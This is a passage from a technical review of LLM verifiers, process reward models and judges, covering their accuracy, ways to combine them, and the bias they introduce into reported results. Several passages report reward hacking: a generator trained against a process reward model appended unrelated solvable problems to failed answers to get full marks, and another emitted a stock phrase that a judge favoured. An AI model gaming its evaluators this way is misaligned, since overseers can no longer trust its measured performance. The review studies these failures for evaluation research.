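| ScalePRM, 14 billion parameters | 72.0 | 67.9 | 64.5 | 65.7 | 67.5 |

Step training raised the 14-billion-parameter model's score by 15.3 points, more than the 9.0 points gained by switching to a 72-billion-parameter model without step training. The trained 14-billion-parameter model beat GPT-4o by 5.6 points on average. Its lead came mostly from the two sets of olympiad-level problems, but GPT-4o was 7.2 points ahead on grade-school problems.

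A larger model supplied the labels, so some of the smaller model's performance may come from the larger one. When Qwen2.5-14B supplied the labels instead, the trained model scored 65.1, still 3.2 points above GPT-4o. Most of the gain therefore doesn't depend on having a larger model label the data.

#### Outside the training data

Rahman and colleagues tested their model only on mathematics. Other step-trained models have done much worse on unfamiliar material. For *Hard2Verify*, Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) collected 200 solutions by GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 to recent, mostly open-ended olympiad-level problems, and human experts marked the 1,860 steps. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B, a process reward model, scored 78.3 on ProcessBench but only 37.3 at finding the first error in these solutions.

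Harder material explains much of this drop. The general-purpose Qwen2.5-72B fell even further, from 61.2 to 16.4, so step training still seems to have helped. But it didn't prepare the model for the subtler mistakes that stronger generators make.

Results from programming suggest more directly that the subject a scoring model is trained on matters. In *Scaling Evaluation-Time Compute with Reasoning Models as Evaluators* (2025), process reward models chose poorly among candidate programs, and adding candidates helped little or made the choice worse. Many of these models had been trained only on math. They also split solutions into steps at line breaks, which may not suit code.

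A generator can also learn to exploit a step-trained model. When Rahman and colleagues used theirs as the reward in reinforcement learning, the generator started ending each failed solution with an unrelated problem it could solve. The scoring model gave these answers full marks while accuracy on the benchmarks fell almost to zero. Strict rules on answer format stopped this. With the rules in place, a 7-billion-parameter generator trained with a version of the scoring model that explains each judgment averaged 47.4% on six benchmarks, compared with 43.9% when training instead checked final answers against the correct ones.

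### Reasoning before the verdict

A model not trained as a verifier can improve its verdicts by reasoning longer. *Scaling Evaluation-Time Compute with Reasoning Models as Evaluators* compared several ways to do this on ProcessBench. The scoring model checked either the whole solution at once or each step separately, reading the problem and the steps so far. It could also repeat its checks and take a majority vote. The table shows F1 scores for two reasoning models from the same family.

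| Method | 7 billion parameters | 32 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| One check of the whole solution | 54.5 | 75.5 |
| Majority vote over eight such checks | 60.9 | 77.8 |
| One check per step | 64.8 | 78.6 |
| Repeated checks of each step | 73.7 | 82.8 |

The solutions average 7.56 steps, so the second and third methods use about the same amount of compute. Checking each step worked better for both models. With one check per step, the 32-billion-parameter model matched Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B, which scored 78.3. With repeated checks, it scored 4.5 points higher.

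For this pair, even repeated checks of every step by the smaller model did not match a single check by the larger one. They didn't save computation either. The computation for each token is roughly proportional to the number of parameters, so 7.56 checks by a 7-billion-parameter model take about as much computation as one check of the same length by a 53-billion-parameter model.

Longer checks also improved the selection of answers. Three generators wrote solutions to 4,680 problems in math, code and science. Reasoning models chose among eight candidates per problem, while scoring models that output a number directly chose among 64, which made the total computation similar. The reasoning models' choices were 4.3% to 6.6% more accurate. Checking each step led them to accept few wrong solutions but reject more correct ones than checking the whole solution did. Averaging the two kinds of score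 gave better results than either alone.

#### More reasoning or more verdicts?

Pandit and colleagues varied the reasoning effort of OpenAI's open gpt-oss models, which have low, medium and high settings. The models marked every step in the Hard2Verify solutions. Their score is the harmonic mean of the true positive and true negative rates.

| Scoring model | Low effort | High effort |
|---|---|---|
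| gpt-oss-20B | 59.7 | 70.9 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 61.5 | 74.6 |

The 20-billion-parameter model at high effort beat the 120-billion-parameter model at low effort by more than nine points. But the larger model gained more from the extra reasoning, so its lead grew from 1.8 points to 3.7 when both used high effort. GPT-5 reached 85.8 at its highest setting, well ahead of both.

Taking more low-effort verdicts hardly changed the score. The researchers drew 32 per solution from gpt-oss-20B and took majority votes over up to 16 of them, but the score stayed far below that of a single high-effort check. They suggest that a scoring model has to work through the steps in order, so many low-effort checks can't replace one high-effort check.

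Yet majority votes did help on ProcessBench, and they improved ScalePRM's labels. The likely difference is how often a single verdict is right, because voting makes the model's more common verdict even more likely. If a scoring model catches a particular error 70% of the time and its verdicts vary independently, a majority of nine verdicts catches it 90% of the time. If a single verdict catches the error only 30% of the time, a majority of nine catches it only 10% of the time.

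On Hard2Verify, weaker models tend to accept incorrect steps. Llama-3.3-70B's results imply that it accepted about 98% of the correct steps and rejected only about 10% of the incorrect ones. Extra reasoning, unlike extra votes, can change a model's verdict. For example, the model may notice that a proof covers only one of two cases.

### Reading the full distribution of scores

The expected value of a model's ratings separates candidates that a single rating would leave tied. Kwok and colleagues used such scores to choose among GPT-5.5's attempts at Terminal-Bench V2, a set of 89 tasks that an AI agent carries out through the command line. For each task, Gemini 2.5 Flash, an older and lighter model, compared five attempts in pairs and picked one.

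GPT-5.5's own success rate was 83.1%, and using Gemini to choose among its attempts raised this to 86.5%. At least one attempt succeeded on 92.1% of tasks, so the gain was a little over a third of the possible improvement, or about three more of the 89 tasks solved. On the 500 tasks of SWE-Bench Verified, using the same method to choose among attempts by three different models solved 78.2%, compared with 76.8% for the best of the three alone. A much weaker scoring model can therefore improve a strong generator's results, but these gains are small.

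#### Three ways to refine the score

The researchers also compared pairs of attempts at the same task, one successful and one failed, and measured how often Gemini gave the successful attempt a higher score. They varied the scoring in three ways.

| Change | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| Rating levels, from 1 to 20 | 73.1% | 77.5% |
| Repeated evaluations, from 1 to 16 | 74.7% | about 77.5% |
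| Criteria, from one to three | 75.2–76.4% | 78.3% |

The three criteria were whether the attempt met every requirement, whether its output had the expected form, and whether the logs showed no signs of failure. Asking the model about each criterion separately stops it from basing its whole judgment on the most noticeable one.

Repeated evaluation works by averaging out random variation. If K evaluations vary independently, the variance of their average is 1/K of the variance of one. Averaging does not reduce a bias that affects every evaluation. Suppose a successful attempt deserves a score 0.05 higher than a failed one, and that the difference between their scores varies with a standard deviation of 0.20 from one evaluation to the next. The table shows how often the successful attempt scores higher if the variation is normally distributed.

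| Evaluations averaged | No bias | Failed attempt always overrated by 0.10 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 40% |
| 16 | 84% | 16% |

Averaging repeated evaluations makes the right choice more reliable, but if the evaluations are biased, it makes the wrong choice more reliable instead. Kwok and colleagues found that the benefit of repetition tapered off, which they attribute to biases shared across evaluations of the harder examples.

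#### How much of the gain comes from breaking ties?

Read this way, Gemini appears to match GPT-5.5, but mostly because the test counts every tie as a failure. A single evaluation by Gemini ranked 74.7% of the pairs correctly, compared with 74.9% for GPT-5.5. GPT-5.5's public interface gives only whole-number ratings and no probabilities, and the model gave both attempts the same rating in 10.9% of pairs. If a coin toss settled these ties, GPT-5.5 would be right about 80% of the time.

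The same correction for ties applies to a combination of the two models. GPT-5.5 wrote an analysis of both attempts, and Gemini read it and scored the attempts. This ranked 80.1% of pairs correctly, 5.2 points more than GPT-5.5's own ratings but no more than those ratings with ties broken by a coin toss. It was also 5.4 points better than Gemini alone, which suggests that the stronger model's analysis helped in a way that finer scoring could not.

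The distribution over ratings can still contain information that a single rating discards. When the pair of database solutions was rated from 1 to 5, the ratings tied in 88 of 100 evaluations and the correct solution won the other 12. Breaking the ties by coin toss would have raised its wins to 56 on average. The expected value on the same scale favored the correct solution 69 times, and a scale with 20 levels did so 77 times.

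Comparing every pair of candidates soon requires a lot of computation, because 20 candidates form 190 pairs. Kwok and colleagues therefore hold a short first round in which each candidate takes part in two comparisons, then compare every candidate only with that round's leaders. In a test with 20 attempts per task, comparing every pair took 13,111 comparisons and chose a successful attempt 67.4% of the time. With one leader, the shorter tournament took 2,570 comparisons and reached 65.8%. A random attempt succeeded 52.6% of the time.

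### Combining several scoring models

Different scoring models make partly different mistakes, so a group of them can be more accurate than any one member. Weighting them equally doesn't guarantee this. Suppose three models give yes-or-no verdicts with accuracies of 90%, 80% and 60%, and independent mistakes. A majority vote is right 87.6% of the time, slightly less than the best model alone. The best way to combine independent verdicts is to give each model a weight of log(a / (1 − a)), where a is its accuracy. The weights here are 2.20, 1.39 and 0.41, so the best model outweighs the other two combined.

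#### Estimating accuracy without answers

These weights require each model's accuracy, which normally takes labeled data to measure. Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues (2025), in *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers*, estimate it from how often the models agree. If two models with accuracies a and b make independent mistakes, they agree when both are right or both are wrong:

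agreement = ab + (1 − a)(1 − b)

This can be rearranged as

2 × agreement − 1 = (2a − 1)(2b − 1)

Three models form three pairs, whose agreement rates give three equations for the three unknown accuracies. In the example, models A and B agree 74% of the time, A and C 58%, and B and C 56%. Solving the equations recovers the true accuracies of 90%, 80% and 60%, provided that each model is better than chance and equally accurate on right and wrong answers.

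The method depends heavily on the mistakes being independent. For example, B and C might share some mistakes and so agree 66% of the time instead of 56%.

| Scoring model | True accuracy | Estimate if B and C agree 56% of the time | Estimate if B and C agree 66% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 90% | 74% |
| B | 80% | 80% | 99% |
| C | 60% | 60% | 66% |

The extra agreement makes the equations overestimate B's accuracy. B then gets enough weight to outvote A and C, and the group's accuracy falls to B's 80%.

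#### Results from 33 scoring models

The researchers' system, Weaver, solves a larger version of this problem and estimates separately how each model scores correct and incorrect answers. It turns every score into a yes-or-no vote, discards the least reliable models and weights the votes of the rest. It also uses known answers to about 1% of the questions to estimate how many candidate answers are correct.

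In the main experiment, Llama 3.3 70B wrote 100 answers to each question, and 33 open scoring models with up to 72 billion parameters judged them. The table shows average accuracy on four math, science and general-knowledge benchmarks.

| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| First answer | 68.4% |
| Majority vote over the answers | 72.2% |
| Reward model ranked highest on a public leaderboard | 72.7% |
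| Unweighted average of the leaderboard's top ten | 69.1% |
| Weaver | 87.7% |
| Perfect selection | 91.9% |

Weaver closed most of the gap between taking the first answer and always selecting the best one, while the unweighted average was barely better than taking the first answer. Weaver also slightly outperformed single answers from OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini, which averaged 86.7%.

This version runs dozens of models, some with about 70 billion parameters. A smaller version, whose generator and scoring models had no more than 8 billion parameters, reached 70.0%, compared with 57.2% for a majority vote over the same generator's answers. That is close to the 71.6% that the 70-billion-parameter generator reached with a majority vote in the same comparison.

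Adding models brought less and less benefit. In tests with up to 15 models, the group beat its best member by as much as 8.5%, but the later additions mostly repeated information the group already had. Saad-Falcon and colleagues attribute this to shared biases on hard examples.

#### Training one small model to copy the group

To reduce the computation needed for scoring, the researchers trained a model with about 400 million parameters to predict Weaver's combined score from the question and the answer. On GPQA Diamond, a subset of the GPQA science questions, the small model kept about 98% of Weaver's accuracy and cut scoring computation by 99.97%. Total computation per question fell less, by about 97%, because the system still had to write 100 answers.

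This is the largest reduction in size among these experiments, but the small model was trained on 80% of the data and tested on the remaining 20%. The result shows that a tiny model can learn to score one type of question, but not that it could replace the group in a new subject.

#### A small scoring model and a majority vote

A vote among the candidates provides additional information and takes no extra compute once they have been generated. *Budget-aware Test-time Scaling via Discriminative Verification* recommends combining the vote with the scores of a small model that outputs a number directly, as in score-weighted voting. Such a model may select poorly on its own, but combined with the vote it can do better than a generative verifier on the same compute budget.

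The advantage comes from having more candidates, which makes the vote more reliable. If writing a solution takes one unit of computation, a written check takes another, and a direct score takes 0.05, then 32 units are enough for 16 solutions with written checks or 30 with direct scores.

This seems to conflict with the finding that reasoning models choosing among eight candidates beat direct scoring models choosing among 64. But the direct scoring models used best-of-N without a vote, so the larger pool also gave them more chances to pick an overrated candidate.

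### Sending doubtful cases to a stronger check

A small scoring model can also decide the clear cases and leave the rest to something more reliable, such as a person, a program that tests the answer or a larger model. Kiyani, Noorani and colleagues (2026) prove in *When to Trust the Cheap Check* that if the small model's scores are calibrated, the best policy based on them needs only two thresholds. The system accepts answers that score above the upper threshold, rejects those below the lower one, and sends the rest to the stronger check.

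The thresholds follow from the costs. Let a strong check cost 1, a wrong acceptance A and a wrong rejection R. For an answer with a score of w, the expected costs are:

- accept: A × (1 − w)
- reject: R × w
- strong check: 1

If A = 10 and R = 5, accepting is the cheapest option when w is above 0.9, and rejecting is the cheapest when w is below 0.2. Here is what this policy costs for 100 answers with illustrative scores:

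| Score | Number of answers | Action | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 40 | Accept | 40 × 0.05 × 10 = 20 |
| 0.50 | 30 | Strong check | 30 × 1 = 30 |
| 0.10 | 30 | Reject | 30 × 0.10 × 5 = 15 |

The total is 65. It would be 100 if every answer went to the strong check. It would be 110 with the small model alone, because that model would have to reject the 30 doubtful answers, half of which are correct. The policy uses 70% fewer strong checks than checking every answer, but it wrongly accepts about two answers and wrongly rejects about three.

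The number of strong checks saved depends on how many answers score outside the thresholds. If the model gave every answer a score of 0.56, which is the share of correct answers in this example, all 100 would fall between the thresholds and need a strong check.

#### Setting the thresholds without calibrated scores

Scores are often badly calibrated, so Kiyani and colleagues also designed an algorithm that adjusts the thresholds as it runs. A user sets the highest acceptable rates of wrong acceptance and wrong rejection. The algorithm occasionally sends a clear case to the strong check as well. If these checks show that it is accepting too many wrong answers, it raises the upper threshold. If it is rejecting too many correct ones, it lowers the lower threshold. Kiyani and colleagues prove that over a long run, both error rates stay near or below their limits, however poor the scores are.

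They tested the algorithm on small Sudoku puzzles, where a language model proposed one digit at a time. The table shows the share of puzzles solved and the average number of strong checks per puzzle.

| Policy | Puzzles solved | Strong checks per puzzle |
|---|---|---|
| Strong check for every digit | 44.2% | 5.32 |
| Error limits of 1% | 43.1% | 2.87 |
| Error limits of 5% | 42.1% | 2.06 |
| Error limits of 10% | 39.0% | 1.24 |
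| Small check only | 33.6% | 0 |

With limits of 1%, the system used 46% fewer strong checks and solved 1.1 percentage points fewer puzzles. With limits of 5%, it used 61% fewer strong checks and kept about four-fifths of the improvement from them.

The reduction in strong checks was smaller on the hardest MATH problems, where the weaker check's scores were less decisive. The system reached 60% accuracy with 2 strong checks per problem, compared with 63.5% accuracy and 2.8 checks when it used the strong check every time.

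The guarantee covers only the average over all cases, and the algorithm uses only the score, not the problem itself, so errors can be common on hard problems if they are rare on easy ones. The guarantee also assumes that the strong check is always right, which is reasonable for a program that tests a Sudoku digit but not for a larger language model. Even GPT-5, the best scoring model on Hard2Verify, had a balanced accuracy of only 86.5% on individual steps.

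The policy would fail if the small model accepted nearly every answer. With fixed thresholds, the wrong answers it accepted would be treated as clear cases and never reach the stronger check. The algorithm that adjusts the thresholds would raise the upper one in response to these mistakes, but it would then send almost every answer to the stronger check, and most of the saving would disappear.

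## When can a model's scores be trusted in place of ground truth?

Researchers also use scoring models to measure a system's accuracy. A scoring model used this way is usually called a judge. It marks one answer per question as correct or incorrect, and the share it marks correct becomes the system's reported accuracy. A judge that scores every answer slightly too high can still pick the right one when choosing among several answers, but it inflates the reported accuracy.

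### How do scoring errors bias a reported result?

As before, T and F are the true and false positive rates, but p is now a system's true accuracy on a benchmark. The observed accuracy is the share of answers that the judge accepts:

observed accuracy = Tp + F(1 − p)

Suppose two systems are both right half the time, and the judge accepts 90% of the correct answers from each. It also accepts 32% of system A's errors and 83% of system B's. Zhou and colleagues measured these last two rates when Qwen2.5-72B scored solutions from a weak generator and a strong one, respectively.

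| System | T | F | True accuracy | Observed accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.32 | 50% | 61% |
| B | 0.90 | 0.83 | 50% | 86.5% |

System B appears to be 25.5 percentage points better, although the only difference is that its mistakes are harder to spot. Solving the equation for p gives a correction:

true accuracy = (observed accuracy − F) / (T − F)

This is 0.29 / 0.58 for system A and 0.035 / 0.07 for system B, or 50% in both cases.

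The correction works only if F comes from the system being measured. A researcher who pooled both systems' errors would get an F of 0.575. The correction would then put system A at 11% and system B at 89%, both further from the truth than the uncorrected figures.

Even a separate estimate of F helps little when F is close to T. System B's F is 0.83, but estimating it as 0.80 gives a corrected accuracy of 65%, and estimating it as 0.85 gives 30%. Errors of the same size in system A's F change its corrected accuracy by less than three percentage points.

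*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) includes both of the judge's error rates in its estimate of accuracy. It also lets them vary between groups of answers, because a judge that is reliable on only some parts of a benchmark can bias the overall result. Averaging the judge's probabilities instead of counting its verdicts doesn't avoid the problem, since the average is accurate only if those probabilities are calibrated on the answers of the system being evaluated.

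#### Can a biased judge still rank systems correctly?

If a scoring model accepted correct answers at the same rate for every system, and incorrect answers at a lower rate that was also the same for every system, it would rank the systems correctly but shrink the gaps between them. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of scoring errors, reports that one language model accepted 33.6% of incorrect answers on MATH-500 and rejected 16.2% of correct ones. At these rates, a system with a true accuracy of 40% would appear to have 54%, and one with 90% would appear to have 79%. The model would overrate the weaker system and underrate the stronger one, halving the gap between them.

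If a judge's error rates differ between systems, it can rank the systems in the wrong order. Suppose a judge marks answers to 100 yes-or-no questions by comparing them with its own answers, 80 of which are right. One system gets the same 80 questions right plus 5 of the other 20, and a better system gets those 80 plus 15 of the other 20. On the 20 questions the judge gets wrong, it marks correct answers wrong and wrong answers correct. It therefore gives the first system 95% and the better one 85%, when their true accuracies are 85% and 95%.

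Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, prove that this reversal happens on yes-or-no questions whenever every system correctly answers all the questions that the judge answers correctly. They also used Llama3-70B's answers to grade ten leading models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Llama3-70B was right on 79% of the questions, but the resulting ranking differed substantially from the true one.

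A judge whose verdicts usually match the truth can still rank two systems in the wrong order. If 85% of its verdicts are right, its errors can shift a system's measured accuracy by up to 15 points in either direction. Without more information about those errors, only a gap of more than 30 points between two systems would guarantee a correct ranking.

### The case for model-based scoring

*Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026) describes human grading as slow and costly, and notes that disagreement between graders makes results hard to reproduce. *EuroExec* (2026), a benchmark of executive decisions, describes human evaluation as the best method for open-ended tasks. But another group of experts would produce different scores, and adding newer models to the benchmark becomes impractical once the original experts are no longer available.

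Programs that check answers take little compute and are consistent, but they cover fewer tasks than language models do. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) proposed language models as judges because most of its questions were open-ended, and rules for grading answers to such questions are very hard to write.

Programs also make mistakes on the tasks they cover. Gupta and Joshi report that when rule-based checkers accept a math answer, they are right at least 99% of the time, but on average they accept only 86% to 93% of correct answers. On general science questions, the share of correct answers they accept falls to between 35% and 58%, often because a correct answer has an unexpected form. A checker that accepted half the correct answers and no incorrect ones would report 40% accuracy for a system that is right 80% of the time. A language model that recognizes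 different wordings could be more accurate.

A small judge can also be good value once its errors are corrected. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) studied how to find the best few items in a set from a judge's pairwise comparisons. Finding a given share of those items cost less with a corrected small judge than with a frontier model. However, the frontier model found all of them for about $0.42, so it was worth paying for when the last few items mattered.

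The strongest argument for model-based scoring is that model judges have agreed well with people in some of the settings researchers have checked. Dorner and colleagues cite 85% agreement with experts on MT-Bench, a test of how well models follow instructions. But good agreement on one kind of material may not carry over to another.

### Do strong judges grade human reasoning accurately?

*RealMath-Eval* (Mao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested four strong models as judges of 224 solutions that high-school students wrote in real exams. Experts had graded each solution step by step. The models received the problem, a reference solution and the grading rubric, so they didn't have to solve the problems themselves.

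For comparison, other language models wrote 224 solutions to the same 14 problems while imitating students, and experts graded these in the same way. The table shows how often each judge matched the experts' score exactly and how often it was off by at least two points.

| Judge | Exact score, students | Exact score, models | Off by 2 or more, students | Off by 2 or more, models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
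| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 37.9% | 57.8% | 26.3% | 17.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 37.7% | 67.6% | 28.7% | 12.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.9% | 51.6% | 41.1% | 26.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 25.9% | 37.4% | 48.7% | 43.4% |

Every judge did worse on the students' work. A second human grader matched the original score on 82% of a sample of 50 student solutions and was never off by two points or more, so the rubric was clear enough to apply consistently.

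Many of Gemini 3 Pro's large scoring errors came from leniency. It was off by at least two points on 64 student solutions. In 41% of these, it misjudged how serious a mistake was, often by giving partial credit for reasoning that wasn't there. In another 31%, the human graders penalized gaps in the logic more heavily than it did.

Changing the grading procedure didn't help much. Three alternatives, including a vote among several judges, left Gemini 3 Pro's rate of exact scores between 35% and 39%, and all three produced more large errors than the original prompt. Mao and colleagues also rewrote 72 badly graded solutions in a standard format without changing their logic, but the judge was still off by at least two points on 89% of them.

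#### A likelihood test

Mao and colleagues suspected that the students' reasoning was less familiar to language models. To test this, they used Qwen3-8B, which was not one of the judges, to measure how predictable the steps in faulty passages were. After each step, they found the highest next-token probability the model gave to any token in the following step. Each passage's score was the highest of these values. Scores averaged 0.11 for students' errors and 0.33 for language models' errors.

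This measure uses only the model's prediction for the next token, not the likelihood of the whole step, and a longer step has more tokens that could match that prediction. But perplexity and two models from other families showed a difference in the same direction, so the difference in predictability is probably real.

Low predictability may not have caused the grading errors, because the two sets of solutions also differ in other ways. For example, the students' work was handwritten and had to be transcribed, although the researchers removed solutions with serious transcription problems. The comparison also covers only 14 problems, so the size of the gap may differ on other exams. Still, the results show that a judge's accuracy on text by language models can overstate its accuracy on text by people.

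### Can a judge tell which steps mattered?

Published analyses may also use a judge to identify the steps that led a model to its answer. In *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026) compared such judgments with measurements of each step's importance. They had the generator complete its solution 50 times from each step and recorded the share of completions that reached its original answer. A step's importance is the change in this share when the step is added.

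A step's effect on the final answer is hard to judge from its text. For example, one solution has two steps that mention a possible mistake. One had no effect on the final answer, while the other uncovered a sign error and raised the chance of reaching that answer from about 52% to 94%.

Du and colleagues called a step consequential if they could be confident that it changed this chance by more than 10 percentage points. In the main test, 1.8% of steps qualified. Four Qwen models with 1.7 to 32 billion parameters then rated the importance of each step. The larger models did better, but the best scored about a ninth of what was achievable given the noise in the measurements.

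Training helped, but mainly on solutions that ended in a wrong answer. Among the 0.5% of steps that the better trained models rated most important, 55% to 60% were consequential in incorrect solutions, compared with only 8% to 16% in correct ones. In incorrect solutions, the consequential step is often the one that states the final answer, which may make it easier to find. Model size made little difference after training, and the 1.7-billion-parameter model did about as well as one with 27 billion.

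Importance and correctness differ, so these results don't show that judges are bad at recognizing correct steps. A necessary calculation has no measured importance if the generator would almost certainly have done it anyway. Still, a judge that finds errors accurately needs a separate test before anyone relies on it to explain how a model reached its answer.

### Ordering items and classifying them

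Some judges rank items correctly but set the thresholds between categories in the wrong places. Best-of-N uses only the ranking, but a reported accuracy depends on the judge's threshold between correct and incorrect.

*STRIVE* (Baghel, Chrabaszcz et al., 2026) tested both abilities on the plausibility of everyday events. Each set contains four sentences that differ only in who performs an action. For example, a goalie, a referee, a hockey player or a ballerina catches a soccer ball on a soccer field. The judge assigns each sentence to one of four categories, from clearly plausible to clearly implausible.

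Eight people rated 120 of these sentences. The researchers measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for agreement at chance level and 1 for perfect agreement. The weighted version gives partial credit for choosing a nearby category, so it mostly reflects whether raters put the sentences in a similar order. The unweighted version counts only exact matches. A judge passes if there is 95% confidence that its agreement with people is no more than 0.05 below people's agreement with each other. The table shows each model's results in its better setting.

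| Judge | Weighted kappa (order) | Passes? | Unweighted kappa (exact category) | Passes? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1, with reasoning | 0.825 | yes | 0.540 | yes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, without reasoning | 0.815 | yes | 0.528 | yes |
| Qwen3-30B, with reasoning | 0.811 | yes | 0.516 | no |
| GPT-5.4-mini, with reasoning | 0.805 | yes | 0.506 | no |
| Qwen3-Next-80B, without reasoning | 0.785 | no | 0.510 | no |
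| Qwen3-4B, with reasoning | 0.763 | no | 0.455 | no |
| Two people | 0.806 | | 0.529 | |

Four models could order the sentences about as well as a person, but only two could also classify them. The 4-billion-parameter model failed both tests. Above that size, larger models didn't always do better. The 30-billion-parameter Qwen model did slightly better than the 80-billion one even when neither used reasoning. The differences near the passing mark are small, so another set of sentences could change which models pass.

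The sentences closest to the line between plausible and implausible were the hardest to classify. For "somewhat implausible" sentences, such as the one about the hockey player, the best judge chose the intended category only 57% of the time.

Baghel and colleagues also tried using likelihood alone, ranking the four people in each set by the probability Qwen3-30B assigned to each, given the rest of the scene. This matched the intended categories for 48% of sentences, compared with 58% for the weakest judge and 68% for the best. Ranking by likelihood therefore did worse than asking even a much smaller model for a judgment.

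### Do judges prefer their own answers for good reason?

Judges often favor their own answers, and stronger models do so more. They may be biased, or their answers may be better. In *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) separated the two explanations by using math, knowledge and programming tasks with checkable answers. Eleven models with 3 to 72 billion parameters compared their own answers with those of seven other models.

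Most of the strong models' self-preference was justified. In MATH500 comparisons where exactly one answer was correct, Qwen2.5-72B was right about 97% of the time when it chose its own answer. Models that solved more problems were also more accurate judges, with correlations of 0.71 to 0.90 across the three kinds of task.

But when Qwen2.5-72B's own answer was wrong and the other model's was right, it still chose its own 86% of the time on MATH500 and 73% on MMLU. Both findings can be true because its answer was rarely the wrong one. If its answer were the correct one in 96 of 100 comparisons, always choosing its own would make it right 96% of the time, but it would be wrong in all four comparisons where the other model's answer was correct.

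Those missed cases matter most when the judge grades a stronger system. Most of the seven other models were much weaker than Qwen2.5-72B, so the share of justified choices would probably be lower against stronger models. Having the judge write out longer reasoning before its verdict reduced harmful self-preference, but a judge that didn't produce any of the answers it compares is safer.

### How many human labels can a judge save?

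Correcting a judge requires some answers with known labels, so the practical question is how many labels the judge saves. A simple method uses the judge on many answers and adjusts for its average error on a small labeled sample:

estimate = judge's average score on the unlabeled answers + average of (true score − judge's score) on the labeled answers

Suppose the judge accepts 80% of a system's 10,000 unlabeled answers. On 200 labeled answers, it accepts 78%, but only 70% are correct, so its acceptance rate is 8 points higher than the true accuracy. Subtracting those 8 points from 80% gives an estimated accuracy of 72% for the unlabeled answers.

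This removes the bias, but the adjustment is only as precise as the labeled sample allows. A refined version gives the judge less weight when its verdicts are a poor guide to the truth. With unlimited judge scores, it is as precise as a human-only evaluation with this many times as many labels:

increase in effective sample size = 1 / (1 − ρ²)

Here ρ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the true scores. For system A at the start of this section, ρ² is about 0.35, so 100 labels combined with the judge's verdicts are as informative as about 155 labels alone. For system B, whose accuracy the judge inflated by 36.5 points, ρ² is about 0.01, so 100 labels with the verdicts are only as informative as 101 alone.

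#### The factor-of-two limit

Dorner and colleagues prove that if a judge's verdicts are right at least half the time, but no more often than the system's answers, even unlimited verdicts can't reduce the number of ground-truth labels needed by more than half.

Suppose a system gets 90 of 100 answers right, and the judge is also right 90% of the time. The judge might catch all ten errors but also reject ten correct answers. Half of its rejections would then be false alarms, and only labels can show which ones. In this case, combining the judge's scores with labels makes each label as useful for estimating the system's accuracy as 1.8 labels without the judge.

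The limit rises as the judge becomes more accurate relative to the system it grades. If the judge makes half as many mistakes as the system, the limit is a factor of four. The newest systems are therefore the hardest to evaluate this way, because there may be no judge that makes fewer mistakes than they do.

The proof assumes that the labeled answers are a random sample and that the judge's verdicts and the true scores are yes-or-no. It covers every unbiased method that uses only these scores and does not model how the judge's errors depend on the question. For judges that output probabilities, Dorner and colleagues prove the limit only for the adjustment method above.

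In tests on MMLU and MT-Bench, using a judge's yes-or-no verdicts reduced the number of ground-truth labels needed by less than a factor of two, except when leading models judged the much weaker Llama2-7B. Using the judge's probabilities instead helped somewhat. With them, Llama3.1-405B slightly exceeded a factor of two when judging Llama3-70B, which was five points less accurate, but not when judging the stronger Claude 3.5.

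The limit doesn't apply when judging is much easier than solving. A judge that can run a program's tests, or that has plenty of training data for one narrow task, may make far fewer mistakes than the system it grades. Choosing more carefully which answers to label can also help, but Dorner and colleagues found that dividing the questions into groups rarely reduced the number of labels needed by more than a factor of two for the strongest systems.

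### How much do published results depend on the grader?

Baghel and colleagues' results show how much the choice of judge can matter. Their system writes sets of four sentences, and a set gets the top grade only if it passes every check. In one version, a judge's feedback guides up to three rounds of revision. The table shows the share of sets that got the top grade.

| Generator and method | Graded by GPT-5.1 | Graded by Qwen3-30B |
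|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1, single pass | 28.3% | 51.7% |
| GPT-5.1, with revision | 75.0% | 41.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, single pass | 28.3% | 51.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, with revision | 74.5% | 56.4% |

When GPT-5.1 scored the sets, revision more than doubled the share with the top grade. Under Qwen3-30B's scoring, revision made GPT-5.1's sets worse and Claude's only slightly better. GPT-5.1 apparently also supplied the feedback, so the revisions may have been partly tailored to how it scores. But Qwen3-30B agreed less well with people about exact categories, so it is not clearly the better judge. The two models' scores may also differ partly because of a check on whether the people in the sentences would look different in a photograph, since human raters often disagreed on that check too.

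A judge's scores are riskier to trust when a generator trains against that judge. Gupta and Joshi describe a judge that tended to accept answers that opened with a stock phrase. After training, 94% of the generator's outputs were "Thought Process:". Even if the judge's scores had been accurate before training, they would have been useless for measuring that system afterward.

### What would justify relying on a judge?

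The most important check is to label a random sample of answers from each system in the comparison and measure directly how far the judge's average is from the truth. In *Smarter Sampling for LLM Judges*, Unell, Dullerud and colleagues ask how few human labels are enough to assess a judge, which matters most in fields such as medicine where experts are expensive.

The sample should be large enough to estimate T and F separately for each system. With 100 incorrect answers and an F of about 0.32, the margin of error on F is about nine percentage points. If a system is right 90% of the time, finding 100 incorrect answers takes about 1,000 labels. Those labels alone measure the system's accuracy to within about two points, so the judge may no longer be needed to estimate it. The judge can still be useful for repeated tests of similar systems, provided that new samples show its error rates haven't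 changed.

The labels must also be independent of the judge. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), a model calibrated on human scores labeled 39 of the 54 code-quality cases. The judge's agreement with those labels is therefore partly agreement between models, which the paper acknowledges as a real weakness.

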